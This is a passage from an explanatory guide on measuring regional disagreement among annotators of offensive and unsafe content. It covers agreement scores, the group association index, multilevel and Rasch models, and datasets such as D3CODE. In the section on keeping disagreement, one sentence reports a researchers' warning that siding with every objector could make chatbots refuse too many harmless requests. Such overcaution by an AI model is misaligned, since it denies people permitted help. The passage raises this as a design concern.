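Wong and colleagues devised such a measure for cases where two groups label the same items. Cross-replication reliability has the same form as alpha, but every pair consists of one annotator from each group:

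> Cross-replication reliability = 1 − dₒ / dₑ

Here dₒ is the average disagreement between two annotators, one from each group, about the same item. The chance term, dₑ, is the average disagreement when their labels come from randomly paired items.

The researchers tried it on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by crowdworkers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. The table shows three of their comparisons. The last column gives what Wong and colleagues call the normalised score, which is the agreement between two cities divided by the geometric mean of the agreement within each (the square root of the two figures multiplied together). The score is close to 1 when the two groups give each item about the same average label, however much individuals disagree.

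| Emotion and cities | Inside the first city | Inside the second city | Between the cities | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

People in Mexico City and Budapest agreed about sadness almost as well across cities as within them. They agreed very little about awe across cities, but people in the same city hardly agreed about it either, so location explains only part of the disagreement. For contentment, each city had a consistent view of which faces showed it, but the two views were unrelated. A manager who looked only at the scores within each city would have thought the task was going reasonably well in both.

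Kuala Lumpur differed from Mexico City and Budapest, which had a normalised score of 0.85 for contentment. Kuala Lumpur's annotators also agreed unusually well about contemplation (0.75, against 0.05 and 0.12 in the other cities). This may reflect a local understanding of these emotions, but the scores would look the same if the annotators shared a habit they had picked up from a trainer or from each other.

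*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) treats similar scores within and between groups as a sign of both internal and external validity. "Validity" seems too strong, because two groups that follow the same mistaken rule will also agree. Similar scores show that either group of annotators would produce much the same labels.

Cross-replication reliability is no better than Cohen's kappa at detecting a one-sided difference. When each group supplies a single label per item, the two measures are identical, so cross-replication reliability would also be 0.54 and 0.52 in the two cases with 100 answers.

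### The group association index

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turn the comparison into a single ratio:

> Group association index = agreement inside the group / agreement with people outside it

The index for a group divides its members' agreement with each other, measured with alpha, by their agreement with outsiders, measured with cross-replication reliability. An index of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. An index below 1 means they agree with outsiders more, which can happen when the group contains two camps.

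To check whether an index could have arisen by chance, the researchers shuffle the annotators' personal details, so that a random set of people becomes "North America", and recompute the index. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled value is more extreme than the original. Because shuffling keeps each annotator's labels together, it guards better than McNemar's test against mistaking one very strict annotator for a strict region.

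The researchers applied the index to the *D3CODE* ratings, counting ratings at or above the midpoint of the scale as "offensive". Davani and colleagues report the same regional figures in their own paper.

| Region | Agreement inside | Agreement with outsiders | Index | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 | Yes |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 | Yes |
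| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 | Yes |
| Arab countries | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.17 | Only before correction |
| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.15 | Only before correction |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.15 | Only before correction |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 | No |
| Sinosphere | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 | No |

"Correction" means allowing for the number of tests, since a few of any large set will look significant by luck.

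North America's index of 1.31 shows that North Americans agreed with each other more than with outsiders, and the difference is unlikely to be an accident of who took part. But agreement within the region was only 0.14, which is too low to show that North Americans share a clear view of what is offensive. One North American's label is a poor guide to another's. The gap between agreement within the region and agreement with outsiders is also only 0.033. The same gap would have given an index of 1.04 if the two figures had been 0.80 and 0.767.

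A high index can also arise when a group is more consistent than other people, even if its average opinion is no different. The normalised score from the previous section corrects for this, because it also takes into account how well the outsiders agree with each other. The published scores for men and women suggest that agreement across all participants was about 0.107. From that figure and the table, agreement works out at roughly 0.105 among people outside North America and 0.113 among people outside the Sinosphere. The normalised scores are then approximately:

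> North America: 0.110 / √(0.143 × 0.105) = 0.90
>
> Sinosphere: 0.087 / √(0.087 × 0.113) = 0.88

By this rough measure, the two regions differed from everyone else by about the same modest amount, although one has the second highest index and the other the lowest. People in the Sinosphere agreed with outsiders less than people in any other region did, and they agreed with each other just as little, so the region's index of 1.00 doesn't mean that they judge comments as everyone else does.

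That index also varied sharply with age. It was 0.41 for people in the Sinosphere aged 30 to 50, and 2.23 for those over 50. The lower figure may reflect nationality more than age. By the earlier counts, about half of the region's 228 participants aged 30 to 50 were Chinese, and the Chinese sample gave unusually low ratings. A group split between Chinese participants and stricter Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese ones could easily have an index below 1. The higher figure may well be an overestimate, because it is based on only 104 people and was the largest among many groups.

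The index would be above 1 both for a region that is stricter than others and for one that is more lenient. It doesn't identify the comments that caused the difference, or distinguish between outsiders in neighbouring countries and those on another continent. Prabhakaran and colleagues add that it can't separate differences of opinion worth keeping from those caused by poor training on one platform.

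### How the scores can mislead

Pooling annotators from different regions is probably the easiest way to miss a regional difference. Suppose each region in case 1 has a large panel whose members agree perfectly. All the disagreement is then between the regions, but if half of the annotators come from each, alpha for the whole pool is still 0.76. If nine in ten come from region A, alpha rises to 0.90, because region B's annotators are too few to lower the score much. The company may then wrongly conclude that its guideline works well.

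Broad categories of people can also hide differences between subgroups. In a second dataset, in which Americans labeled chatbot safety, Prabhakaran and colleagues found an index of 0.91 for white annotators as a whole, but 1.26 for white men and 0.75 for white women. White men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

Small panels also limit what a shuffling test can show. If three annotators in each of two regions label every item, there are only 20 ways to divide the six people into two groups of three. Even if everyone in one region is stricter than everyone in the other, the real division and the same division with the regions swapped make up 10% of the possibilities, so the test can't reach the usual 5% threshold no matter how many items these people label. With five annotators per region, there are 252 possible divisions, and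 those two make up only 0.8% of them.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that 20 annotators per comment are enough to attribute a divided response to particular groups, whereas many datasets have three to five. But the right number depends on the task and the analysis. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each annotator's habits raised the best number of annotators per item from 40 to 100 for a set of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 for a set of toxic comments.

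With an even number of annotators, the result may depend on the tie-breaking rule. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers' and experts' choices between pairs of chatbot answers, with two people from each group judging each pair. The two experts disagreed half the time, so the tie-breaking rule often determined their "majority" choice. Depending on the rule, the experts and the crowd picked opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons. When Jha kept only the comparisons on which each group was unanimous, the figure was 9.2%, which is probably too low for the whole dataset because those comparisons were easier.

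Leaving out "I do not understand" answers can also create a regional difference in measured agreement. Davani and colleagues excluded them from their *D3CODE* analysis, although they were about three times as common in some regions as in others. If people in some regions were more inclined to guess instead, their guesses stayed in the data and lowered the agreement there. The effect is probably small. Suppose that 4% of a region's answers were random guesses. Both answers in a pair would be genuine about 92% of the time (0.96 × 0.96), so agreement of 0.14 would fall to about 0.13. That drop is still about a third of the gap between North Americans' agreement with each other and their agreement with outsiders. Guessing can't explain the whole table, because sub-Saharan Africa had few "I do not understand" answers but one of the highest levels of agreement.

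Training also raises agreement between the regions, whether annotators abroad now understand the rule better or have merely learned which answer passes the test. Wong and colleagues recommend having people the company trusts relabel a random sample. If the crowdworkers agree with each other far more than the trusted group does, they may be colluding or following a guideline that leaves out the difficult part of the task. The company could also collect labels twice, first after annotators have read the guideline but before they have seen any gold answers or talked to each other, and again after training.

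Fixed cut-offs make these problems worse because any high score passes, whatever produced it. Many projects use a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, in which a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and those above 0.8 as strong. Wong and colleagues consider such thresholds unreasonable for subjective tasks, and report that scores for toxicity are typically between 0.2 and 0.4.

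A cut-off also implies more precision than most projects have. In case 1, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.35 to 0.72, which covers three of Landis and Koch's grades. If a cut-off of 0.8 were applied to each region separately, two regions whose annotators had been thoroughly trained to follow opposite rules would both pass.

### A minimum set of figures

The most useful thing a company can publish is the individual labels, with an anonymous number for each annotator and the annotator's region. Jha had to abandon two of four datasets because one had a single annotator per conversation and the other contained only combined scores. If privacy or a contract rules out publication, the company should at least report the following for each pair of regions and each version of the guideline:

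1. The number of items that both regions flagged, that only one or the other flagged, and that neither flagged, in total and for each topic chosen in advance. In case 1, the totals are 18, 2, 17 and 63. For ratings on a scale, this becomes a larger table of one region's ratings against the other's.
2. The share of items that each region flagged, and the difference with its confidence interval. In case 1, the shares are 20% and 35%, and the difference is 15 points (7 to 23). McNemar's statistic can go beside it.
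3. Raw agreement and one chance-corrected score, both inside each region and between the two, with confidence intervals and the name of the coefficient. For cross-replication reliability, Wong and colleagues suggest estimating the interval by recomputing the score on many random resamples of the data.
4. The number of annotators in each region, the number per item, and the rule for breaking ties.
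5. The number of "I do not understand" and skipped answers in each region, and what the company did with them.
6. The training, gold answers and discussions that annotators in each region had before they labelled these items.

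## Deciding what a disagreement means

A company with these figures knows how much two regions disagree and which is stricter, but not why. It needs to know why before it can act, because a clearer guideline won't help annotators who were tired, and more training won't help those who understood the rule and object to it.

### Five causes of the same disagreement

Suppose the messaging company's dataset includes the message "Nice of you to turn up, grandad." Under the original workplace rule, two of the three home annotators mark it as inappropriate, but only one of the three abroad does. The table lists five possible causes of the disagreement, with a check and a response for each.

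| Cause | What may have happened | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | An annotator abroad clicked the wrong button | Show the same person the message again some weeks later | Correct the label, or collect enough labels to outvote it |
| An ambiguous item or missing context | Nobody can tell whether a friend is teasing or a manager is telling off an older employee | Add a line about who is speaking | Show the context in the task, or accept "unclear" as an answer |
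| Unfamiliar language | An annotator took "grandad" literally and pictured a family chat | Ask for a paraphrase | Use somebody who knows the language better, or correct the translation |
| A difference in reading | The annotators abroad think "unsuitable for a workplace" means pornography and threats | Explain what the phrase covers and ask again | Rewrite the guideline and relabel the affected items |
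| A difference in values | Both groups understand the message and the rule, but the annotators abroad consider jokes about age friendly | Explain the phrase and ask again; the disagreement remains | Keep both labels, or have somebody choose one openly |

The check for the last two causes is easy to get wrong. If the company announces that the rule covers jokes about age, everyone may mark the message as unsuitable because they were told to. The company should define the word without giving away the answer, for example by explaining that "unsuitable" means "likely to humiliate the person who receives it". It should also ask for the annotator's own opinion, with no penalty for disagreeing. Any remaining disagreement may still partly reflect local facts, because a joke about age may actually be more humiliating in one country than in another.

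The company also needs a comparison group of annotators who see the original message again without the added context. Some items were disputed only because someone clicked the wrong label by chance, so they will look less disputed the second time even if nothing has changed. Without the comparison group, the company may credit the context with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

### Labelling the same item twice

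*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) tested how often people repeat their own labels. Native German speakers who were fluent in English labelled 96 texts, half in German and half in English, as hateful or not. Between two and eight weeks later, they labelled the texts again, half in the same language as before and half in the other. The analysis covers the 22 people who completed both rounds and passed every attention check.

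On average, participants gave 25.5% of the texts a different label than before, while pairs of participants disagreed on 35.8%. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals labeling inconsistently. One participant repeated only 20% of their labels, far below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, which looks more like confusion about the buttons than a change of mind.

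Having annotators label the same item more than once can also help to identify ambiguous items. If annotators repeat their own labels but differ from each other, the item is probably subjective. If they also change their own labels, it is more likely to be ambiguous or difficult.

The study also tested whether language affected people's judgements. Earlier research had found that bilingual people feel swearwords less strongly in their second language. This could distort a study such as *D3CODE*, in which everyone labels in English, because a milder reaction to a foreign language would look like a regional difference of opinion. If language had changed people's judgements in this study, they should have repeated their labels less often when a text switched language, but they repeated them on 76.9% of the texts that switched and 72.3% of those that didn't.

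This is mildly reassuring for companies that translate their items carefully. But the sample was small, and fluent speakers of two closely related languages are an easy case. The study also didn't compare regions. To separate language from region, researchers could recruit German-English bilinguals in both Germany and Britain and give everyone half of the items in each language. A gap between the two languages within each country would suggest an effect of language, and a gap between the countries in the same language would suggest an effect of region. Bilinguals may be unusual in both countries, so the results might not apply to everyone else.

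Repeating items is fairly cheap. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF data reflects real preferences, estimates that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-label project adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. It recommends at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator.

### Consistent answers to a different question

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types:

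- **Non-attitude:** The annotator has no opinion but has to answer. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers would exclude such responses or give them less weight.
- **Constructed preference:** The annotator forms an opinion on the spot, based on whatever comes to mind. One person gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The remedy is to ask a better question and interpret the answers cautiously.
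- **Measurement artifact:** The rating comes from a fault in the task or from inattention. A chatbot merely repeated the user's words, and an annotator rated this at 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The project should fix the task or screen its annotators.
- **Genuine preference:** The annotator has a real opinion, though it may not be fully settled. Developers can train on these responses and should preserve differences between people.

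To see how common each type was, the researchers searched the PRISM dataset, where people rate their own conversations with chatbots. They found 44 cases in which the same person had given identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. These proportions do not apply to ratings in general, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ones. They also judged for themselves whether anybody could have a real preference about the content, so inconsistent ratings of greetings were almost bound to count as non-attitudes.

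An annotator can pass every consistency check and still interpret a criterion differently from other annotators. Suppose one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Each may rate consistently month after month, but a project that averages their ratings will mix two different measurements. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend going beyond consistency checks, with methods such as interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria and testing for measurement invariance. If the interpretations differ, they advise fixing the question rather than building a separate model for each group.

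Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Their data came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 chatbot prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri's team split these people into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew panels of five from each half, and compared their majority labels with those of panels drawn from everybody.

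According to the paper's appendix, removing the less consistent half of the annotators changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and removing the more consistent half changed it for 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two separate comparisons.

"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here. The measure compares how much a person's ratings vary within a topic with how much they vary in random sets of that person's ratings. Somebody who rates every prompt about self-injury near 90 would therefore count as more consistent than somebody who gives 20 to a worried parent's question and 95 to a request for methods, although the second person may have read more carefully. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so filtering made the labels stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. A company that filters annotators this way should at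 least check how many it loses from each region.

### A model with annotators, items and regions

The five checks work on individual items. To find out whether region matters across a whole dataset, researchers often use a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of the annotator, the item and the region together. In its simplest form, the rating that annotator *i* gives item *j* is:

> Ratingᵢⱼ = β₀ + β(region of *i*) + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

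Here β₀ is the baseline rating, and the next term is the shift for the annotator's region. uᵢ is how much stricter or more lenient this annotator is than others in the region. vⱼ is how harmful people find this item compared with others, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder. Suppose the baseline is 1.0, the region adds 0.2, the annotator is strict and adds 0.5, and the item is mild and subtracts 0.4. The model predicts 1.3. If she gives a 2, the remainder is 0.7. For yes-or-no labels, the same sum predicts the logarithm of the odds of a "yes".

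The uᵢ term stops the model from treating a thousand ratings by one strict person as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about her country. Researchers can also add terms for age, gender and ethnicity, so that the model doesn't attribute an effect of age to a region whose annotators happen to be young. They then fit the model with and without the region term. If region matters, the fuller model will fit better, and the variance of uᵢ will usually shrink because region explains part of the differences in strictness between annotators.

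This version assumes that a region shifts every item by the same amount, so it can detect a threshold shift but may miss differences in how annotators read the items. Opposite differences, like the earlier ones over alcohol and religion, could cancel out and leave the region term at zero. Detecting them would require a separate regional effect for each topic or item.

### Region in eight safety datasets

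Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, fitted models of this kind to existing safety datasets. Among 1,062 candidate records, they found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic details about the annotators. Three are *D3CODE*, CREHate and the survey of Facebook users by Jiang and colleagues. The other five are DIVE and CulturalFrames, in which people judged AI-generated images; PRISM and DICES-990, which contain conversations with chatbots; and NLPositionality, which contains possible hate speech.

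The researchers grouped countries into cultural zones using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which is based on the World Values Survey. The map places countries on two axes, from traditional to secular values and from survival values (emphasizing economic and physical security) to self-expression values. The zones don't always follow geography. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

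The table shows the result of adding cultural zone to a model that already included age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The last column gives the share of items that probably only one cultural group would consider unsafe, estimated using a method described below.

| Dataset | Fall in annotator variance | Significantly better fit | Unsafe for one group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | 18.5% | Yes | Not tested |
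| DICES-990 | 6.5% | Yes | 13.1% |
| *D3CODE* | 4.8% | Yes | 10.9% |
| Facebook survey | 3.2% | Yes | 3.0% |
| NLPositionality | 2.1% | No | 11.1% (one of nine items) |
| CREHate | 1.1% | Yes | 11.1% |
| PRISM | 1.1% | Yes | Not tested |
| DIVE | None (rose by 0.3%) | No | 13.9% |

Cultural zone improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, and the variance between annotators fell by an average of 4.6%. The average is only 2.7% without CulturalFrames, where annotators from each culture judged a separate set of images, so a difference between zones could come from the images. PRISM has a similar problem because people rated their own conversations. The best evidence therefore comes from the other four datasets where the fit improved, in which people from different zones rated the same items.

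Even these four show only that zone is associated with strictness. The annotators may also have differed in education, experience of paid labelling or command of English, and the models did not include these factors.

### Items that only one cultural group finds unsafe

To find out which items are affected, Saakyan and colleagues combined the zones into four groups, one for each quarter of the map. They then estimated the probability that exactly one group would consider an item unsafe.

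One of their examples is a *D3CODE* comment that called something disgusting and asked how many decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". None of the eight annotators from secular, self-expression countries rated it as harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did. The calculation has three steps:

1. Start by assuming that any share of a group, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely to find the comment unsafe. After five votes of "unsafe" out of five, the probability that a majority of the traditional group finds it unsafe is 1 − 0.5⁶ = 0.984.
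2. After no such votes out of eight, the same probability for the secular group is 0.5⁹ = 0.002. The probability that a majority there does not find it unsafe is therefore 0.998.
3. Multiply the probability that the traditional group objects by the probability that the secular group doesn't: 0.984 × 0.998 = 0.98.

If there are more groups, the calculation includes the probability that each of them would not object. The researchers count an item as culturally sensitive if its score is above 0.5. By this definition, about 10% of items in most of the datasets were sensitive. With a stricter cut-off of 0.7, the average share fell to 3.4%.

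Some of these items were probably flagged by chance. Suppose two groups of three annotators come from the same population, and each annotator is equally likely to label an item "safe" or "unsafe". Of the 64 possible combinations of votes, 14 give a score above 0.5, so the method would flag the item 22% of the time even with no cultural difference. For an item that only one person in ten finds unsafe, the rate is about 4%. With the 0.7 cut-off, the rate for the evenly divided item falls to 3%. A company that uses this score should shuffle its annotators between groups, recompute the score, and count the items that are still flagged.

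"Unsafe" is also a broad term here. For most of the datasets with rating scales, the researchers counted anything above the lowest rating as unsafe, even if a group found the comment only slightly offensive. A threshold shift at the mild end of the scale could therefore produce many sensitive items. The share that a project would miss also depends on whom it leaves out. In *D3CODE*, 289 of the 4,453 usable comments (6.5%) were unsafe only for the traditional, survival group, and 126 (2.8%) were unsafe only for the secular, self-expression group.

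Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could replace some of the annotators. They trained two models and prompted two others to predict each group's verdict. On DICES-990 and CREHate, all four models beat a rule of always answering "unsafe". They did not beat it consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with all four groups.

The two trained models were somewhat better at selecting items for people to check. On a test set split evenly between culturally sensitive items and items safe for everyone, the better model scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that combines missed items and false alarms. Flagging every item would score 0.67. Models trained on *D3CODE* did not reliably find sensitive items in the other datasets, so a company would probably have to label some of its own data in several regions first. All four models were small, and today's best ones may do better.

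### Why a small regional effect can still matter

If region explains only a few percent of the differences between annotators, whether it is safe to ignore depends on how many items are close to the cut-off.

Suppose a company rates chatbot answers on a scale and removes those above a cut-off. The answers' average ratings are centred on the cut-off with a standard deviation of 1 point, and individual ratings of each answer vary by the same amount. Region B's ratings are 0.3 points higher than region A's. Region accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ratings, but with large panels, the two regions' majorities disagree about every answer whose average is within 0.15 points of the cut-off, which is 12% of the answers. If the cut-off is instead 2 points above the typical answer's rating, they disagree about only 1.6%.

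The problem may be smaller in ordinary traffic than in the datasets above, because their creators often chose contentious items. A company can estimate its own risk by counting how many of its items are near the cut-off.

Small panels make the regional effect hard to see. For an answer exactly at the cut-off in this example, 44% of people in region A and 56% in region B would choose "unsafe". Two panels of five would reach opposite majorities 52% of the time if they came from different regions and 48% of the time if they came from the same region. A single disputed item is therefore very weak evidence of a regional difference, even when one exists.

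### From a group to a person

Several researchers doubt that group membership is useful for explaining labels. They have good evidence that individuals differ much more than groups do. In the *D3CODE* ratings, for example, country accounted for only 2.9% of the variation.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, warn against inferring what a person thinks from the average of a group, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. If white annotators are on average more likely to label African American English as toxic, it doesn't follow that a particular white annotator is.

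Researchers trained a model to predict the toxicity labels that 5,002 people gave, using examples of each person's earlier labels. Adding information about gender, age, education or sexual orientation didn't significantly improve the predictions, and randomly assigned groups worked about as well as real ones. For women, the average score was 62.2 out of 100 without group information, 62.3 with people's real gender, and 62.4 with random groups.

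One explanation is that the model had already learned what it needed from each person's labels. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) therefore also tested predictions for people whose labels the model had never seen, using five tasks that included offensiveness, politeness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Age, gender, race and education hardly improved these predictions.

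These details did seem to help with people the model had already seen, but mainly those with a unique combination of details. The model was apparently using the combination to recognise a person rather than learning how groups such as older women with degrees tend to label. But Orlikowski and colleagues mention another study that found demographic details more useful than an annotator's identity, so the result may depend on the data and the type of model.

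The annotators in both experiments were all in the United States, so neither experiment tested region. Both also measured how well a model predicts one person's label, which is a different task from predicting a majority. In the example above, knowing that somebody lives in region B hardly helps predict her label, yet region B's majority differs from region A's on 12% of the answers. The company can use regional labels to decide how its app should treat borderline messages in a country. But it shouldn't assume that a particular user there will agree, and it shouldn't reject an annotator's label because it is unusual for her country.

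### Whether to keep or resolve a disagreement

Li and colleagues argue that projects should keep disagreement as information about people's values. They found that 10 of 13 measures of annotators' backgrounds and psychology significantly predicted harm ratings. Annotators who had experienced more online abuse, for example, tended to give higher ratings. But together the measures explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. They say most of the variation came from the prompts, which limited what any trait could explain.

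That is a fair point, but the significance tests are less convincing. The model had a term for each prompt but none for each annotator, like uᵢ, so it treated one strict person's 150 ratings as if they were independent evidence about the effect of her education or politics.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence for keeping disagreement. They predicted harm ratings more accurately when they adapted their models to individual annotators, which would not have worked if the disagreement were all random. But a stable difference between annotators isn't always a difference in values. A model could learn that one annotator avoids the top of the scale, or that another takes "harmful" to mean "illegal", and predict both annotators' ratings very well. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want projects to check what the responses measure before deciding how to combine or preserve them.

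The two positions are compatible if a company handles each disagreement according to its cause. Correcting a slip, supplying missing context or replacing a bad translation doesn't erase anyone's values. When annotators read a rule differently, the company should clarify it and collect new labels, because the annotators were answering different questions. It should also keep the original labels as evidence that the rule was unclear.

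Differences in values are harder to resolve, because the app must either hide the "grandad" message or show it. Under a prescriptive guideline, the company can choose one rule, but it should record that people in one region understood the rule and disagreed with it. Under a descriptive guideline, the disagreement is part of what the company set out to measure, and reducing it to one label would discard that information.

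Keeping disagreement also doesn't mean always siding with whoever objects. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with objectors could lead to censorship and make chatbots refuse too many harmless requests. In *D3CODE*, it would mean treating 485 comments as unsafe everywhere, although the researchers estimate that only one of the cultural groups objects to each.

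## Testing for a systematic shift between regions

If annotators in one region are simply stricter than those in another, a company can compensate by using a different cut-off for that region. If they also read the rule differently, a new cut-off will correct some labels and spoil others. A multilevel model with one shift per region can't distinguish these two cases. To tell them apart, the company needs annotators in every region to label the same set of items, called bridge items, so that it can compare the regions item by item.

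### One item for each possibility

Suppose annotators in both countries apply the original workplace rule to a message that calls a colleague's report "rubbish". They all consider it ruder than a polite request to redo the report and milder than calling the colleague an idiot. But most home annotators mark it as inappropriate, and most annotators abroad don't. Both groups rank the three messages in the same order, so the difference in their labels is a threshold shift.

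The lunchtime beer photograph shows that home annotators and annotators abroad read the rule differently. Home annotators think it covers anything that breaks company policy, so they rank the photograph as worse than "rubbish". Annotators abroad think it is about how colleagues treat each other, so they rank the photograph among the most harmless items. Changing the cut-off can't make the two rankings match.

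If the two countries differ in neither threshold nor reading, a message such as "Are you slow or just lazy?" will rank the same in both and have the same chance of being marked. The question then has measurement invariance, meaning it measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. A threshold shift changes the scale, and a difference in reading changes what the question measures.

### The procedure

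1. Choose bridge items that range from harmless to clearly inappropriate and cover every topic the company wants to test. People in each region should first confirm that the items make sense there.
2. Have annotators in every region label them in the same weeks, under the same version of the guideline, without gold answers or corrections.
3. Use all the bridge items together to estimate how strict each region is in general.
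4. Look for items or topics on which the regions still differ after allowing for general strictness.

The fourth step needs far more annotators than most projects have. If 50% of annotators in one region and 73% in the other would mark an item, a company needs about 70 people per region to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five per region, a company can hardly test single items, so it should group items into topics chosen in advance.

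### The many-facet Rasch model

One way to carry out steps 3 and 4 is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. Its main use is in exams where several examiners mark the same work. Applied to annotation, it takes this form:

> log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side compares an annotator's chance of choosing answer *k*, such as "agree", with the chance of choosing the answer just below it, such as "neither agree nor disagree". It is the logarithm of the odds, measured in units called logits. The right side has four terms:

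- θ is the item score, or how offensive the comment is.
- δ is the question difficulty. "Is this comment insulting?" has a low difficulty because a comment doesn't have to be very hateful to earn a "yes". "Does it call for killing people?" has a high one.
- α is the annotator's severity.
- τₖ is the response threshold, or how much harder it is to reach answer *k* than the answer below it.

Suppose a comment scores 1.5, the question about insults has a difficulty of −0.5, the annotator's severity is 0.3, and the threshold for "agree" is 0.7. The sum is 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 1, so the annotator is about 2.7 times as likely to choose "agree" as "neither". If the question about killing has a difficulty of 2, the sum for the same comment is −1.5, and the annotator is about a fifth as likely to choose "agree" as "neither".

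"Severity" can be confusing here because a severe annotator, like a severe examiner, gives low scores, in this case for offensiveness. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) point out in *Rating the Raters* that annotators with a higher severity (α) are less likely to label a comment as hateful, so most people would call them lenient. To compare two regions, a company can average α over each region's annotators. The region with the lower average is stricter.

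### A one-logit difference in strictness

For a single yes-or-no question, the four terms reduce to one number for each comment and annotator. The table shows what happens if region B is one logit stricter than region A on every comment.

| Comment | Logits in A | "Offensive" in A | Logits in B | "Offensive" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 88% | 3 | 95% |
| Borderline | 0 | 50% | 1 | 73% |
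| Mild | −2 | 12% | −1 | 27% |

Region B's annotators are equally strict about all three comments, even though the gap is 23 percentage points for the borderline comment, 15 for the mild one and 7 for the clear one. Percentages alone could therefore suggest that region B has a particular problem with borderline comments. If half of region B's annotators had instead called the mild comment offensive, the gap on that comment would be two logits. General strictness would explain one of them, and the company should find out what caused the other.

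The table also shows why a bridge set shouldn't contain only obvious cases. For a comment at 4 logits, the same difference in strictness raises the share from 98% to 99%, and a company would need thousands of annotators to detect that change.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists several doubtful assumptions of the basic model, including that all raters are equally consistent and that their severity doesn't change as they work. Suppose annotators in one region don't know the language well and guess on a fifth of the items. Their chance of marking a clear comment falls from 88% to 80%, and their chance of marking a mild one rises from 12% to 20%. They would seem lenient about clear comments and strict about mild ones, which a company could mistake for a difference in how they interpret the comments. More flexible versions of the model can help. *VetScore* (2026),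 a study of potentially harmful claims in answers about animal health, gives each annotator separate response thresholds, so that the model can represent someone who avoids the top of the scale.

### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The best-known use of the model on annotators is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and had 11,143 crowdworkers label them. The workers answered ten questions about each comment, on matters such as respect, insult, dehumanisation, violence and genocide, rather than only whether it was hate speech. The model combined the answers into one score per comment, on a scale from supportive to genocidal.

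Each crowdworker labelled 26 comments. Twenty were ordinary comments, each labelled by about four people. The other six came from a shared reference set and covered six levels of hatefulness. Two people with no ordinary comments in common could therefore still be compared through the reference comments, either directly or through a chain of other annotators. A company could copy this design by using the same reference set in every region and drawing the remaining items from each region's own messages. It would need more reference items per person, though, because a single yes-or-no question reveals much less about an annotator than ten questions do.

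Kennedy and colleagues also argue that annotators don't have to agree. If two people differ greatly in severity, they should give the same comment different labels, and the model can allow for this as long as each reads the questions consistently. But all the crowdworkers were based in the United States, so the corpus can't show whether the method works across countries.

### Nine language models on the same questions

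Sachdeva and Boudol gave the ten questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They kept the comment scores and question difficulties estimated from people's answers, and calculated each model's severity on the same scale. All nine models were more inclined than the median person to choose answers that rated a comment as more hateful. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less inclined to do so.

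The researchers then added a term for each combination of model and question, to find differences that general severity couldn't explain. All nine models were more likely to label a comment "hate speech" than their severity predicted, but most were less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. One comment was about violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models rated it violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models rated it genocidal. The question asked whether the comment called for deliberately killing a large group, and the researchers think the models took such wording more literally. The same pattern between regions would be a difference in how annotators read the question.

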